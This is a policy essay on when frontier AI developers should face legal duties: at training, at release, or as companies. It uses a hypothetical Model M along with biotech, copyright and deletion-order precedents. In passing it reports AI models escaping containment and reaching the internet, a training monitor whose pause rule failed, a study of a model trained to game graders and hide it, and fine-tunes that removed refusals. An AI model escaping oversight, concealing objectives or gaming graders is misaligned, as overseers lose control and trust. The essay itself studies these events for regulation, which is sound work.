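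It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act still applies to Model M while it is being tested, because its maker has abandoned its plan to sell it. The Commission might claim that the duty to assess risks continues, but according to its official, it would not enforce the Act unless the model escaped. In California, the company would have clearer duties if it used the model internally, including a review before that use became extensive. It has so far avoided these duties by using Model M only in tests. The table shows what each law requires, or would have required, of such a developer.

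| Law | Training | Storage | Testing | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | Report current and planned runs above 10²⁶ operations | Report who holds the weights and how they protect them | Report the results of safety tests | No separate duty |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Safety protocol, security and means of shutdown before training starts | Protect the model against theft | Allowed | Forbidden if the risk of disaster is unreasonable |
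| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notify the Commission of models above 10²⁵ operations; assess risks if the model is meant for the EU market | Protect the model, on the same condition | Disputed, especially if a model escapes | Probably covered for product work in the EU; exempt if solely for scientific research |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Publish and follow a safety framework | Follow the published plan for securing unreleased weights | Report incidents that meet the narrow definition | Review before extensive use; regular summaries to the state |
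| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Register before developing a model in the state; publish and follow a framework | As in California | As in California, but normally within 72 hours | As in California |

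## Choosing between rules on training, on release and on the developer

Under current laws, Model M's maker could train the model and keep it. A legislature that wanted to change this would have to decide whether a developer's duties begin when it trains a model, when it releases one or a customer uses it, or when the company becomes big enough to build dangerous models. Each choice covers only some dangers and places the burden on different people.

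### The case for acting at training

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can restrain dangerous AI much more easily before someone trains it than afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. Inspectors can find a building that holds 50,000 chips, but they can't search every office that might have a rack of eight.

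Copies are the other difficulty. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, so a thief could carry them out on a pocket-sized drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips, in addition to the saved snapshots. A developer that deleted all of them could not prove it to a suspicious government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The developer could also keep a secret copy more easily than any outsider could.

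A rule on training covers models that never leave the company. A rule on release would not have applied to the research models that broke into Hugging Face, or to Claude Mythos Preview during the weeks when Anthropic's staff used it before the public had heard of it.

The weakness of training rules is that officials have to decide in advance which runs are dangerous, mostly by counting operations. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that training compute is fairly easy to measure and tracks ability well among models of the same type, and that a high threshold spares small developers. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Model M took 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At the slower rate, a developer could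 match it with fewer than 10²⁶ after about 17 months, and at the faster rate after less than five. Barnett would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which makes the policy far more intrusive.

A training rule would directly burden the largest developers, but the public would also have to wait longer for useful models. If a regulator blocked ten training runs because each had a 30% chance of producing a dangerous skill, on average seven of those models would have been harmless.

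### The case for waiting until release or use

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, objects to holding a model's creator responsible for what other people do with it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he compares the creator to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, who cannot ensure that nobody will misuse the product. If the law made such developers liable, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general tools. He would instead regulate risky applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

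Howard is right that nobody can foresee every use of a general model. But a developer whose tests show that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen has foreseen that use, so the comparison with a word processor no longer fits. His objection also concerns liability for misuse, and it has much less force against a duty to secure the weights, which a developer can fulfil without predicting what anyone will do with them.

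The best argument for waiting is that danger depends on the circumstances. The same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a nurse or a murderer, and a rule on use can treat the two people differently. Britain chose this approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a 2022 policy paper which held that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Ministers left regulation to each industry's existing regulators. The release of ChatGPT later that year raised fears that this would not be enough, and Ritchie and colleagues now propose a regulator to oversee the most advanced development.

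Rules on use can also be expensive for people who have never built a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examined a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required written risk plans for AI that influenced decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed a plan, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill would have required plans from many ordinary companies, although only five to ten American firms build the most advanced models.

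A rule on release would leave most of the cost with the developer. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators could eventually decide, after independent tests, whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. Officials would judge a finished model instead of a forecast of what it could do, so they would block fewer harmless models. But the rule would not cover models that are stolen or escape before release, and a developer that expects a refusal may use its strongest model internally instead.

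Supporters of later rules also worry that early ones would protect the largest firms from competition. A high compute threshold exempts a start-up only until it tries to compete with those firms. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 2% of a $1 billion budget but only 0.1% of a $20 billion one. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by charging fees in proportion to a firm's size and paying for the tests itself.

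### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place duties on the developer as an organisation. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI in the past year, or plans to this year. They compare this to the regulation of banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run.

They were partly reacting to SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which became more capable by spending longer on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly trained with too little compute for the bill to have covered it. Caputo (2025) similarly warned that rules tied to large pre-training runs would become less effective if progress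 came from other sources.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules written for individual models would miss dangers that do not belong to any one model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or let a rival state steal a training method. It might also connect a skilled agent that knows nothing about pathogens to a weak model that knows a lot about them. Regulating the developer instead, as they propose, also removes the question of when a fine-tuned model counts as a new one. Under the present state laws, that question lets companies treat every change as minor. Under their approach, a developer would regularly report any dangerous ability it had found in whatever it was "training, storing, or deploying", so Model M would be in the first report after its tests.

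They also explain why the law should not apply only to models with proven dangerous abilities. If it did, a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for them.

One objection is that a company could split itself up to avoid the rule. A developer that spends $1.2 billion might create three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already treat commonly controlled companies as one in banking and labour law, and that the split would be conspicuous in an industry with so few large firms.

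Small developers could fall outside both the spending rule and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A start-up could, for example, spend $30 million fine-tuning an openly published model on virology papers without being covered by either. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. Strict limits on possessing models might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend spending heavily on defences for critical infrastructure.

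A spending threshold also determines only who has duties, not what those duties are. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that no American law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate, and that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. If a law only required large companies to write a plan and follow it, they could keep weakening it.

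One proposal would have the industry write binding rules through a body supervised by a government agency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to the American securities industry, which has such a regulator. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, critics mainly fear that the companies would capture the body or that it would write stifling rules. Capture seems the greater danger because the body would have so few member companies that nearly all the experts writing its rules would have worked for them.

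### Four training duties, from mildest to strictest

The law must also specify what a developer has to do before or during training. The mildest duty is to notify officials. President Biden's order required this, and Belfield would start there too. Notifying officials takes little effort and gives them time to prepare, but it does not stop a training run they consider reckless.

The next step is a written argument that the run is acceptably safe, which engineers call a safety case. Belfield's version would include the skills the developer expects the model to have, the developer's security, and its plans for testing. Operators of nuclear power stations already write safety cases. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any advanced run of reinforcement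 learning. It concedes that these documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases also do little good unless someone outside the company can reject a bad one.

A licence gives an official that power. Belfield thinks regulators might eventually approve each large training run in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. But officials would have to decide when they know least about the model. Permission in stages is more promising, and the companies have moved towards it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory checkpoints tied to agreed limits on ability, according to 罗 (2026) in the *Beijing News* article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which developers would have to show that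 their safeguards work before they pass each limit. OpenAI has not specified where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

The strictest rule bans any training run above a certain size. Miotti (2023) drafted a worldwide ban of this kind in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. MIRI's more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. At its actual speed, Model M's training run would have become illegal under that limit after about five hours.

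MIRI's drafters also wanted to stop people from improving existing models. Many of these have openly published weights, so a ban on using them would fail, but large modifications take enough computing power for inspectors to notice. The draft therefore forbids using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Governments would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let foreign inspectors check compliance. The drafters would have preferred to limit models by what they can do, but chose to limit operations because these are easier to define and measure.

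Unlike every milder duty, a ban works even if nobody can predict what a model will be able to do. For the same reason, it would stop an enormous amount of harmless work. It also needs the agreement of the United States and China. Barnett accepts that leaders are unlikely to allow the necessary inspections today, though he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite their deep distrust.

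### How Europe regulates modified organisms

European biologists already work under separate rules for making a dangerous thing and for releasing it. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, and Directive 2001/18/EC covers the deliberate release of modified organisms, including crops. The European Union adopted the first versions of both in 1990. Contained use includes modifying an organism, growing it, storing it and destroying it, so a laboratory has duties even if it never intends to release anything.

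Before starting, the laboratory must assess the harm the organism could do and put the work in one of four classes. Adding a harmless gene to baker's yeast would normally be class 1, where the risk is negligible. Modifying the Ebola virus would be class 4. The class determines the containment and the permission the laboratory needs. The table shows how each step might apply to training.

| Step | In the laboratory | For a training run |
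|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Judge the possible harm and choose a class | Forecast dangerous skills from smaller runs and the last model |
| Deal with doubt | Use the stricter containment unless there is good evidence for less | Guard the model as dangerous until tests suggest otherwise |
| Start low-risk work | Class 1: notify the authority of the premises once, then keep records | Register the data centre once, then train ordinary models freely |
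| Start medium-risk work | Class 2: notify; at new premises, normally wait 45 days | Notify before each run, with a short wait for a new developer |
| Start high-risk work | Classes 3 and 4: get written consent, normally within 45 or 90 days | Get written consent before training |
| Respond to new information | Tell the authority, which can change, suspend or end the work | Report alarming tests during the run |
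| Respond to an accident | Report a significant escape immediately | Report an escape or theft even if nobody is hurt |

A laboratory that has consent to make an organism still needs separate consent to release it. The laboratory applies to a national authority for an experimental release, such as a field trial. It needs a further approval to sell the organism, which normally lasts no more than ten years. The idea is to loosen containment step by step, as each stage provides evidence about the next.

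The system's main lesson for AI is that a rule on making things can be strict for the most dangerous work without burdening everyone else. Thousands of European laboratories routinely modify microbes. The rules on release have blocked much more. For years, European farmers have commercially grown only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize. Critics who fear that training rules would stifle research should worry at least as much about badly designed release rules.

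The comparison with biology is weakest at the first step, classification. A biologist who modifies a virus starts with a known virus, whereas a developer may learn the right class only after the training run is over. Destruction is also easier in biology, because heat and steam reliably kill a flask of bacteria. Both differences favour a cautious first classification for any run much larger than the developer's last one.

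### Free speech and the right to compute

American developers could challenge a training rule on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. An appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, reasoning that programmers use readable source code to communicate ideas. The court later agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling is no longer binding, but lawyers still cite its reasoning.

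*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are machine instructions that nobody can read. Scher works at MIRI, so he has an interest in finding limits on AI R&D constitutional. The distinction is still sensible, and it helps the case for training rules more than the case for release rules. A law against running a computation leaves a company's engineers free to publish their methods, while a law against posting weights online looks more like a ban on publishing.

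A court might still decide that building a language model is a form of speech. Mark and Scher think a licensing requirement could be upheld even then if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows appeals to a judge, and makes the government justify each refusal. The 45-day and 90-day limits in the European directive would be a good starting point for setting deadlines.

An outright ban is riskier. To stop a publication in advance, the government must show that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the 1971 case about the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The limits on research in MIRI's treaty would be the easiest part to challenge, since they restrict what scientists may tell one another.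 But in 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from teaching terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, even without proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher expect judges to find help with biological weapons a more convincing reason for restricting AI than loss of control.

Some states have tried to protect developers by statute. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which its governor signed in April 2025, allows the state to restrict the private use of computing for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Conservative groups have promoted similar bills elsewhere. A developer in Montana could use the act to challenge a local cap on training compute, arguing that the cap is too broad because most large models are harmless. A licensing rule that applied only to training runs with a serious forecast of danger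 would be easier to defend.

Such acts are a smaller obstacle than their name suggests, because valid federal law overrides state law and Montana's legislature could amend its own act at any time. A right written into a state constitution would bind later legislatures, but valid federal law would still override it.

### What OpenAI's pauses show about feasibility

OpenAI has twice halted advanced training without wrecking its business, so opponents of training rules can no longer object that nobody knows whether a company could do this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company had also begun to monitor models much more closely during training, which it estimated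 would add about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored.

The August changes came with an emergency rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour, and that staff must pause the run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

The rule failed within weeks. On September 20 a model in training reached the internet without permission while working on a search task. According to 罗, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff were confused about whether to pause it, and they did not shut it down by hand until two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports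 that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on October 1.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and reviews each model before staff may use it for work. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), adds that a halt order now stops the output of research jobs within 35 seconds.

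These events are good evidence that a large developer can stop a run, pay for monitoring, and put a checkpoint between training and internal use. They also suggest that a law should require an automatic halt and regular drills, because a written instruction to pause was not enough in September. They are weaker evidence about the cost of a compulsory pause, because OpenAI chose when to stop and restart and could afford the delay. A smaller company might not survive a compulsory pause of several months.

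OpenAI's policies also show how much the choice of starting point matters in practice. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, "irrespective of deployment plans". *Path to Astra* reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model was the first to reach that level, for hacking. But the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers models the company has released and only in some cases models it uses internally. The *Preparedness Framework* therefore applies earlier than the policy that regulators are most likely to enforce.

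A voluntary pause also gives competitors time to catch up, and OpenAI uses this as an argument for common rules. The *Beijing News* article points out that the companies asking everyone to slow down are the ones in the lead. Their motives may well be mixed, but a rule that slows the leaders most, such as one with a high spending threshold, would be hard to explain as an attempt to hold back smaller rivals.

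### A sample duty, tried on Model M

A legislature could combine a spending threshold, which identifies the large developers, with staged permission during training. It would need a separate trigger for small biological models. A short version might read:

1. A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI, or that trains any model mainly on data about pathogens, must notify the regulator 45 days before a major training run and submit a forecast of the model's dangerous skills.
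2. The developer must test for those skills after each quarter of the planned computation. It must stop training if the model could seriously help someone cause mass deaths.
3. The developer may resume training, or keep the weights for more than 30 days, only with the regulator's written consent. The regulator must decide within 45 days and give reasons for a refusal, and the developer may appeal to a court.

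Suppose Model M's maker spends enough to fall under the law. It submits its forecast of a 30% chance of dangerous biological skill and begins the 100-day run. It tests the model on days 25, 50, 75 and 100, using a ten-step laboratory procedure that, like the one described earlier, fails if there is a single mistake.

| Day | Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the procedure |
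|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 75 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 95% | 59.9% |

On day 75 the testers see a model that fails 97 times in 100, and they reasonably conclude that it could not seriously help anyone. On day 100 it succeeds more often than not. The second clause now requires the company to stop the training run, but the run has already finished, and the company may have saved several dangerous snapshots since the last test. The duty has therefore failed to prevent the training, although the third clause still requires the company to persuade the regulator that it has a good reason to keep Model M and can guard it.

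The legislature could require more frequent tests and make developers stop training when a model gets 70% of the individual steps right. That rule would have halted Model M's training on day 75. It would also halt the training of models that would never get much further, including some that would have helped people design vaccines. Their developers would have to wait up to 45 days each time for permission to resume training.

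## Exceptions for safety research and orders to delete a model

If a developer needs a regulator's consent to keep a dangerous model, the regulator must decide which reasons to accept. Safety research is the most plausible reason, because some researchers build harmful models on purpose to measure the danger or learn how to detect it. Deletion is the obvious answer for a model that nobody has a good reason to keep, but American officials who have ordered deletion have mostly had to take the company's word that it complied.

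### Building a harmful model to study it

For example, in the gpt-oss study, OpenAI tested harmful versions of a model before publishing its weights. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained one copy to comply with dangerous requests, after which it almost never refused them and was no less capable. They also trained one version on biology, with web search, and another on hacking.

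The team compared these versions with OpenAI's o3 and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. The hacking version scored below o3, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

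OpenAI then published gpt-oss but kept the weights of the harmful versions private. The team had not given the Chinese models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. This strengthens the case for publishing. But Wallace and colleagues warn against judging a model only by how much danger it adds, because the small increases from a series of releases could add up to a large one.

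Other researchers give a model a hidden fault to see whether anyone can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to please the automated graders that score answers during training, even at the user's expense, and to conceal this. For example, its training documents described graders as favouring recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes that didn't need it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

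The experiment needed a deliberately faulty model because the researchers had to know the right answer to judge the investigators. The experiment also suggests that anyone investigating a suspicious model may need the weights, which is a reason not to delete them too early.

### How to word an exception

A law could exempt anyone who builds a dangerous model for safety research. But outsiders can see what someone has built more easily than why, as in the dispute over America's secret biodefence projects. A company could teach its next product to hack, call the work a study of hacking risk, and leave the skill in the product. Lawmakers could require that research be the sole purpose, but that might exclude the gpt-oss study, which also helped OpenAI decide whether to publish a product. A better test would be whether the researchers could have answered the same question with a weaker model.

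Lawmakers could instead exempt particular people or organisations, as Britain plans to do for testing whether models can produce abuse images. Researchers would then know in advance whether they were protected. But a company on the list might use its exemption to do dangerous work that has little to do with safety, and small groups that do valuable research might never get on it. For example, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues, many of them outside the large AI companies, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

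An exception for anyone who contains the model securely would be easier to enforce than one based on motives, because inspectors can check locks and network connections. However, it would let a company build something far more dangerous than its research required. The company may also be wrong about how secure its containment is, as OpenAI was when it believed its test environment was closed before its models broke out in July 2026. Complete isolation could also make some tests less accurate. Most of the improvement in the biology version of gpt-oss came from web browsing and from no longer refusing, so an offline test might have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. Researchers could sometimes use a saved copy of the relevant websites, at extra cost.

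The remaining possibility is to require approval for each experiment. An official can then weigh the experiment's purpose, the people involved and the containment together, but a researcher can describe the work vaguely or classify it as harmless. The United States has long had these problems with experiments on germs.

### What happened when American biologists needed approval

Some biologists make a virus more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might start or to prepare a vaccine. Critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the original COVID-19 virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The university's safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, but federal officials learned of it from the news. The university and the federal officials disagreed about whether the university should have told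 them beforehand.

A new federal policy was due to combine two separate review systems on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Universities had already prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which criticised the previous administration's oversight as insufficient. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days, until September 2, 2025, to revise or replace the policy. The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

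Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the replacement policy looks at the possible consequences of an experiment, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of germs. Under the policy, the United States Government (2026) will not fund research that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, certain results that could seriously harm society, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists treatment. If a proposal might lead to such a result, a single independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. The body checks that the work is safe enough to fall outside the ban, rather than licensing dangerous experiments.

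Researchers first judge for themselves whether their work might be dangerous and declare their answer in writing. Each year, reviewers may audit up to 25% of the declarations of no danger. Researchers caught making a false declaration can lose their federal funding for up to five years, which should deter universities. But the policy cannot stop a company that takes no federal money, and the government acknowledges that doing so would require a new law.

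The policy also does not apply to purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Officials will monitor how biologists use AI, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that they have not banned its use in hazardous projects. A company could therefore train a model to design a more dangerous virus without breaking these rules, even with federal money, but the rules would apply if it sought federal money to make the virus.

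The suspension continues until the agencies issue their own instructions and set up the reviews. They have until January 16, 2027 to issue the instructions. If they take that long, the suspension will have lasted more than 20 months and stopped some projects that reviewers might have found acceptable.

A similar system for AI would need to cover privately funded research, because companies pay for nearly all the largest models. It would also need to suit faster research. A team that ran six short experiments, each depending on the last, and waited 90 days for permission each time would spend 540 days waiting. A regulator could avoid this by approving the whole series in one decision, with limits on the models used and requirements for containing them.

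The American rule on unexpected results is worth copying. If funded work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researchers must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Betley and colleagues did not expect their result, so prior approval could not have dealt with it.

The most workable exception for AI would combine approval with containment. A research group of any size would state its research question, explain why a weaker model would not be enough, and set a date for destroying the harmful version. Work like the chocolate experiment should need no approval, because a model that spoils recipes could harm almost no one.

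### Orders to delete models trained on people's data

A developer can break privacy or copyright law while training a model, so officials have already had to decide what to do with the resulting model. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete data it had deceptively collected from Facebook users. The order also covered anything made from the data, "including any algorithms or equations" (Locke Lord, 2024).

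Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' faces and other physical features. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the accusations. The order became final in May 2021, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

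Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, welcomed the deletion of the models. JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted it with earlier settlements that fined Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but let them keep what they had built with the data. The FTC also has a practical reason to demand deletion, since it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It later obtained similar orders against the weight-loss app Kurbo, the camera company Ring, the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Rite Aid case arose from how the chain used face recognition on its customers, not from how the model was trained. Mintz (2024) expected the settlement to encourage more deletion orders against AI.

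Deleting a whole model can be excessive if the unlawful data contributed little to it. Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that courts should consider how blameworthy the developer was, how much each side would suffer, and whether a narrower order would work. The objection to deletion is strongest for general-purpose models. Everalbum's face recognition depended on photographs of faces, but the makers of a large language model might have to destroy years of work because of a few thousand unlawful documents among billions.

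### What the copyright courts decided

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that American law allowed Anthropic to train its models on the books and to scan printed books it had bought, but not to fill a permanent library with pirated copies (summary reproduced in Sookman, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, 2025). Alsup also noted in his order that Anthropic "retained pirated copies even after deciding it would not use them" for training again (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025).

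Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the company must destroy the pirated files and any copies, except what the law requires it to preserve. It does not have to destroy any model. Anthropic said it had used none of those files to train the models it released commercially. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three later appeals. Two are from law firms or groups of firms that want a share of the legal fees, and the third is from an author who objects to the size of the payments and the exclusion of some books.

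A court in Munich went further in November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce song lyrics. The court concluded that the lyrics "are reproducibly fixed in the models" (translated by Taylor Wessing, 2025), so the models themselves contained copies. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on equipment in Germany. It did not order OpenAI to destroy a model. The judges accepted that a developer cannot easily remove data after training but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further copying (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*). OpenAI has appealed.

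Days earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a copyright claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes image models. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training because it could not prove the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was an unlawful copy, but the judge disagreed because the weights did not contain or reproduce Getty's pictures, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. She later allowed Getty to appeal on that point.

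| Case | What happened to the data | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts | Delete every model trained wholly or partly on users' biometric data |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025–26) | Destroy the pirated files and copies of them | No order |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025, under appeal) | Stop reproducing and storing the lyrics in Germany | No order to destroy it, though it may have to change |
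| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) | No order, because Getty dropped the claim about training | The model is not an unlawful copy |

The German and British courts' disagreement matters because copyright laws often let judges order the destruction of unlawful copies. If a model counts as an unlawful copy, a judge could order the destruction of the model as well as the data. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that deleting the data after training lets the developer keep the benefit of what the model learned from it. They propose that the developer return to a snapshot of the model saved before it was trained on the unlawful data, and retrain from there. Judge Alsup would reject their assumption that training without permission is unlawful, but their proposal makes sense where the law does prohibit it. It would be less useful against a dangerous skill that came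 from lawful training in coding or science, because there may be no particular data to leave out.

### When to delete, and when to wait

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and interview staff, but these measures can't prove that every copy is gone. In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had deleted face recognition models trained on about three million photographs from the dating site OkCupid, which had given it the photographs in 2014 without telling the people in them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether versions of the models survive elsewhere.

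A hidden copy does limited damage in a privacy case, because the company cannot openly sell it. But if a model can help someone make a pathogen, one surviving copy may be as dangerous as a hundred. A deletion order is therefore much more useful if the developer has kept a list of every snapshot and copy since training began.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation prompted by safety incidents. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for internal documents and marketing materials, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If OpenAI had deleted the research model that broke into Hugging Face, it would have removed a danger, but nobody could have tested the company's account of the model. The Everalbum order handled this conflict sensibly by letting the company keep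 anything the law required as evidence, provided it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the legal duty to keep the material ended, the company had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had deleted it.

A court could make the delay safer by putting the weights in secure custody. For example, an independent laboratory could hold an encrypted copy on a machine with no internet connection, while the developer and the regulator each held part of the key. Suppose this cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 0.2% and investigators need six months. If, as assumed earlier, one theft in a hundred leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people, expected deaths during the investigation fall from about 1 to about 0.1. But the court should order the move only if the new store is more secure than the old one. The developer must also secure or delete its remaining copies.

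A fine works better than a deletion order when the developer broke a rule but the model turned out to be harmless, because destroying a useful model would also punish its customers. The fine must still be large enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If a developer saves $50 million by skipping a compulsory safety step and has a 25% chance of being caught, it would expect to profit unless the fine is at least $200 million. Even a fine that large would not be enough if the model is still dangerous, because the developer could pay it and keep the weights.

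### What should happen to Model M

None of the research exceptions would cover training Model M, because the company wanted a useful general model. They might cover keeping it, and the company would have a good case if it were studying how to stop such a model from helping a murderer and could show that a weaker model would not be enough. A regulator could then approve the work for a year, on machines with no internet connection. If the research ended and the company kept the weights anyway, it would be in a similar position to Anthropic, which kept the pirated books after deciding not to train on them again.

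If the testers also fine-tuned a copy of Model M in biology, that copy is the easiest to justify under a research exception. It is also the hardest to justify keeping after the research, because anyone who stole it could skip the fine-tuning. The company should delete it as soon as outside experts have checked the results.

No court could order the company to delete Model M just for training it, since the training was lawful. Under the sample duty, however, the regulator could refuse to let the company keep the weights. The regulator should then put the model in custody while experts repeated the tests, and afterward order the company to delete every copy and snapshot on its list. The company should keep the test reports, without any instructions that a murderer could use, so that it could still answer for its decisions.
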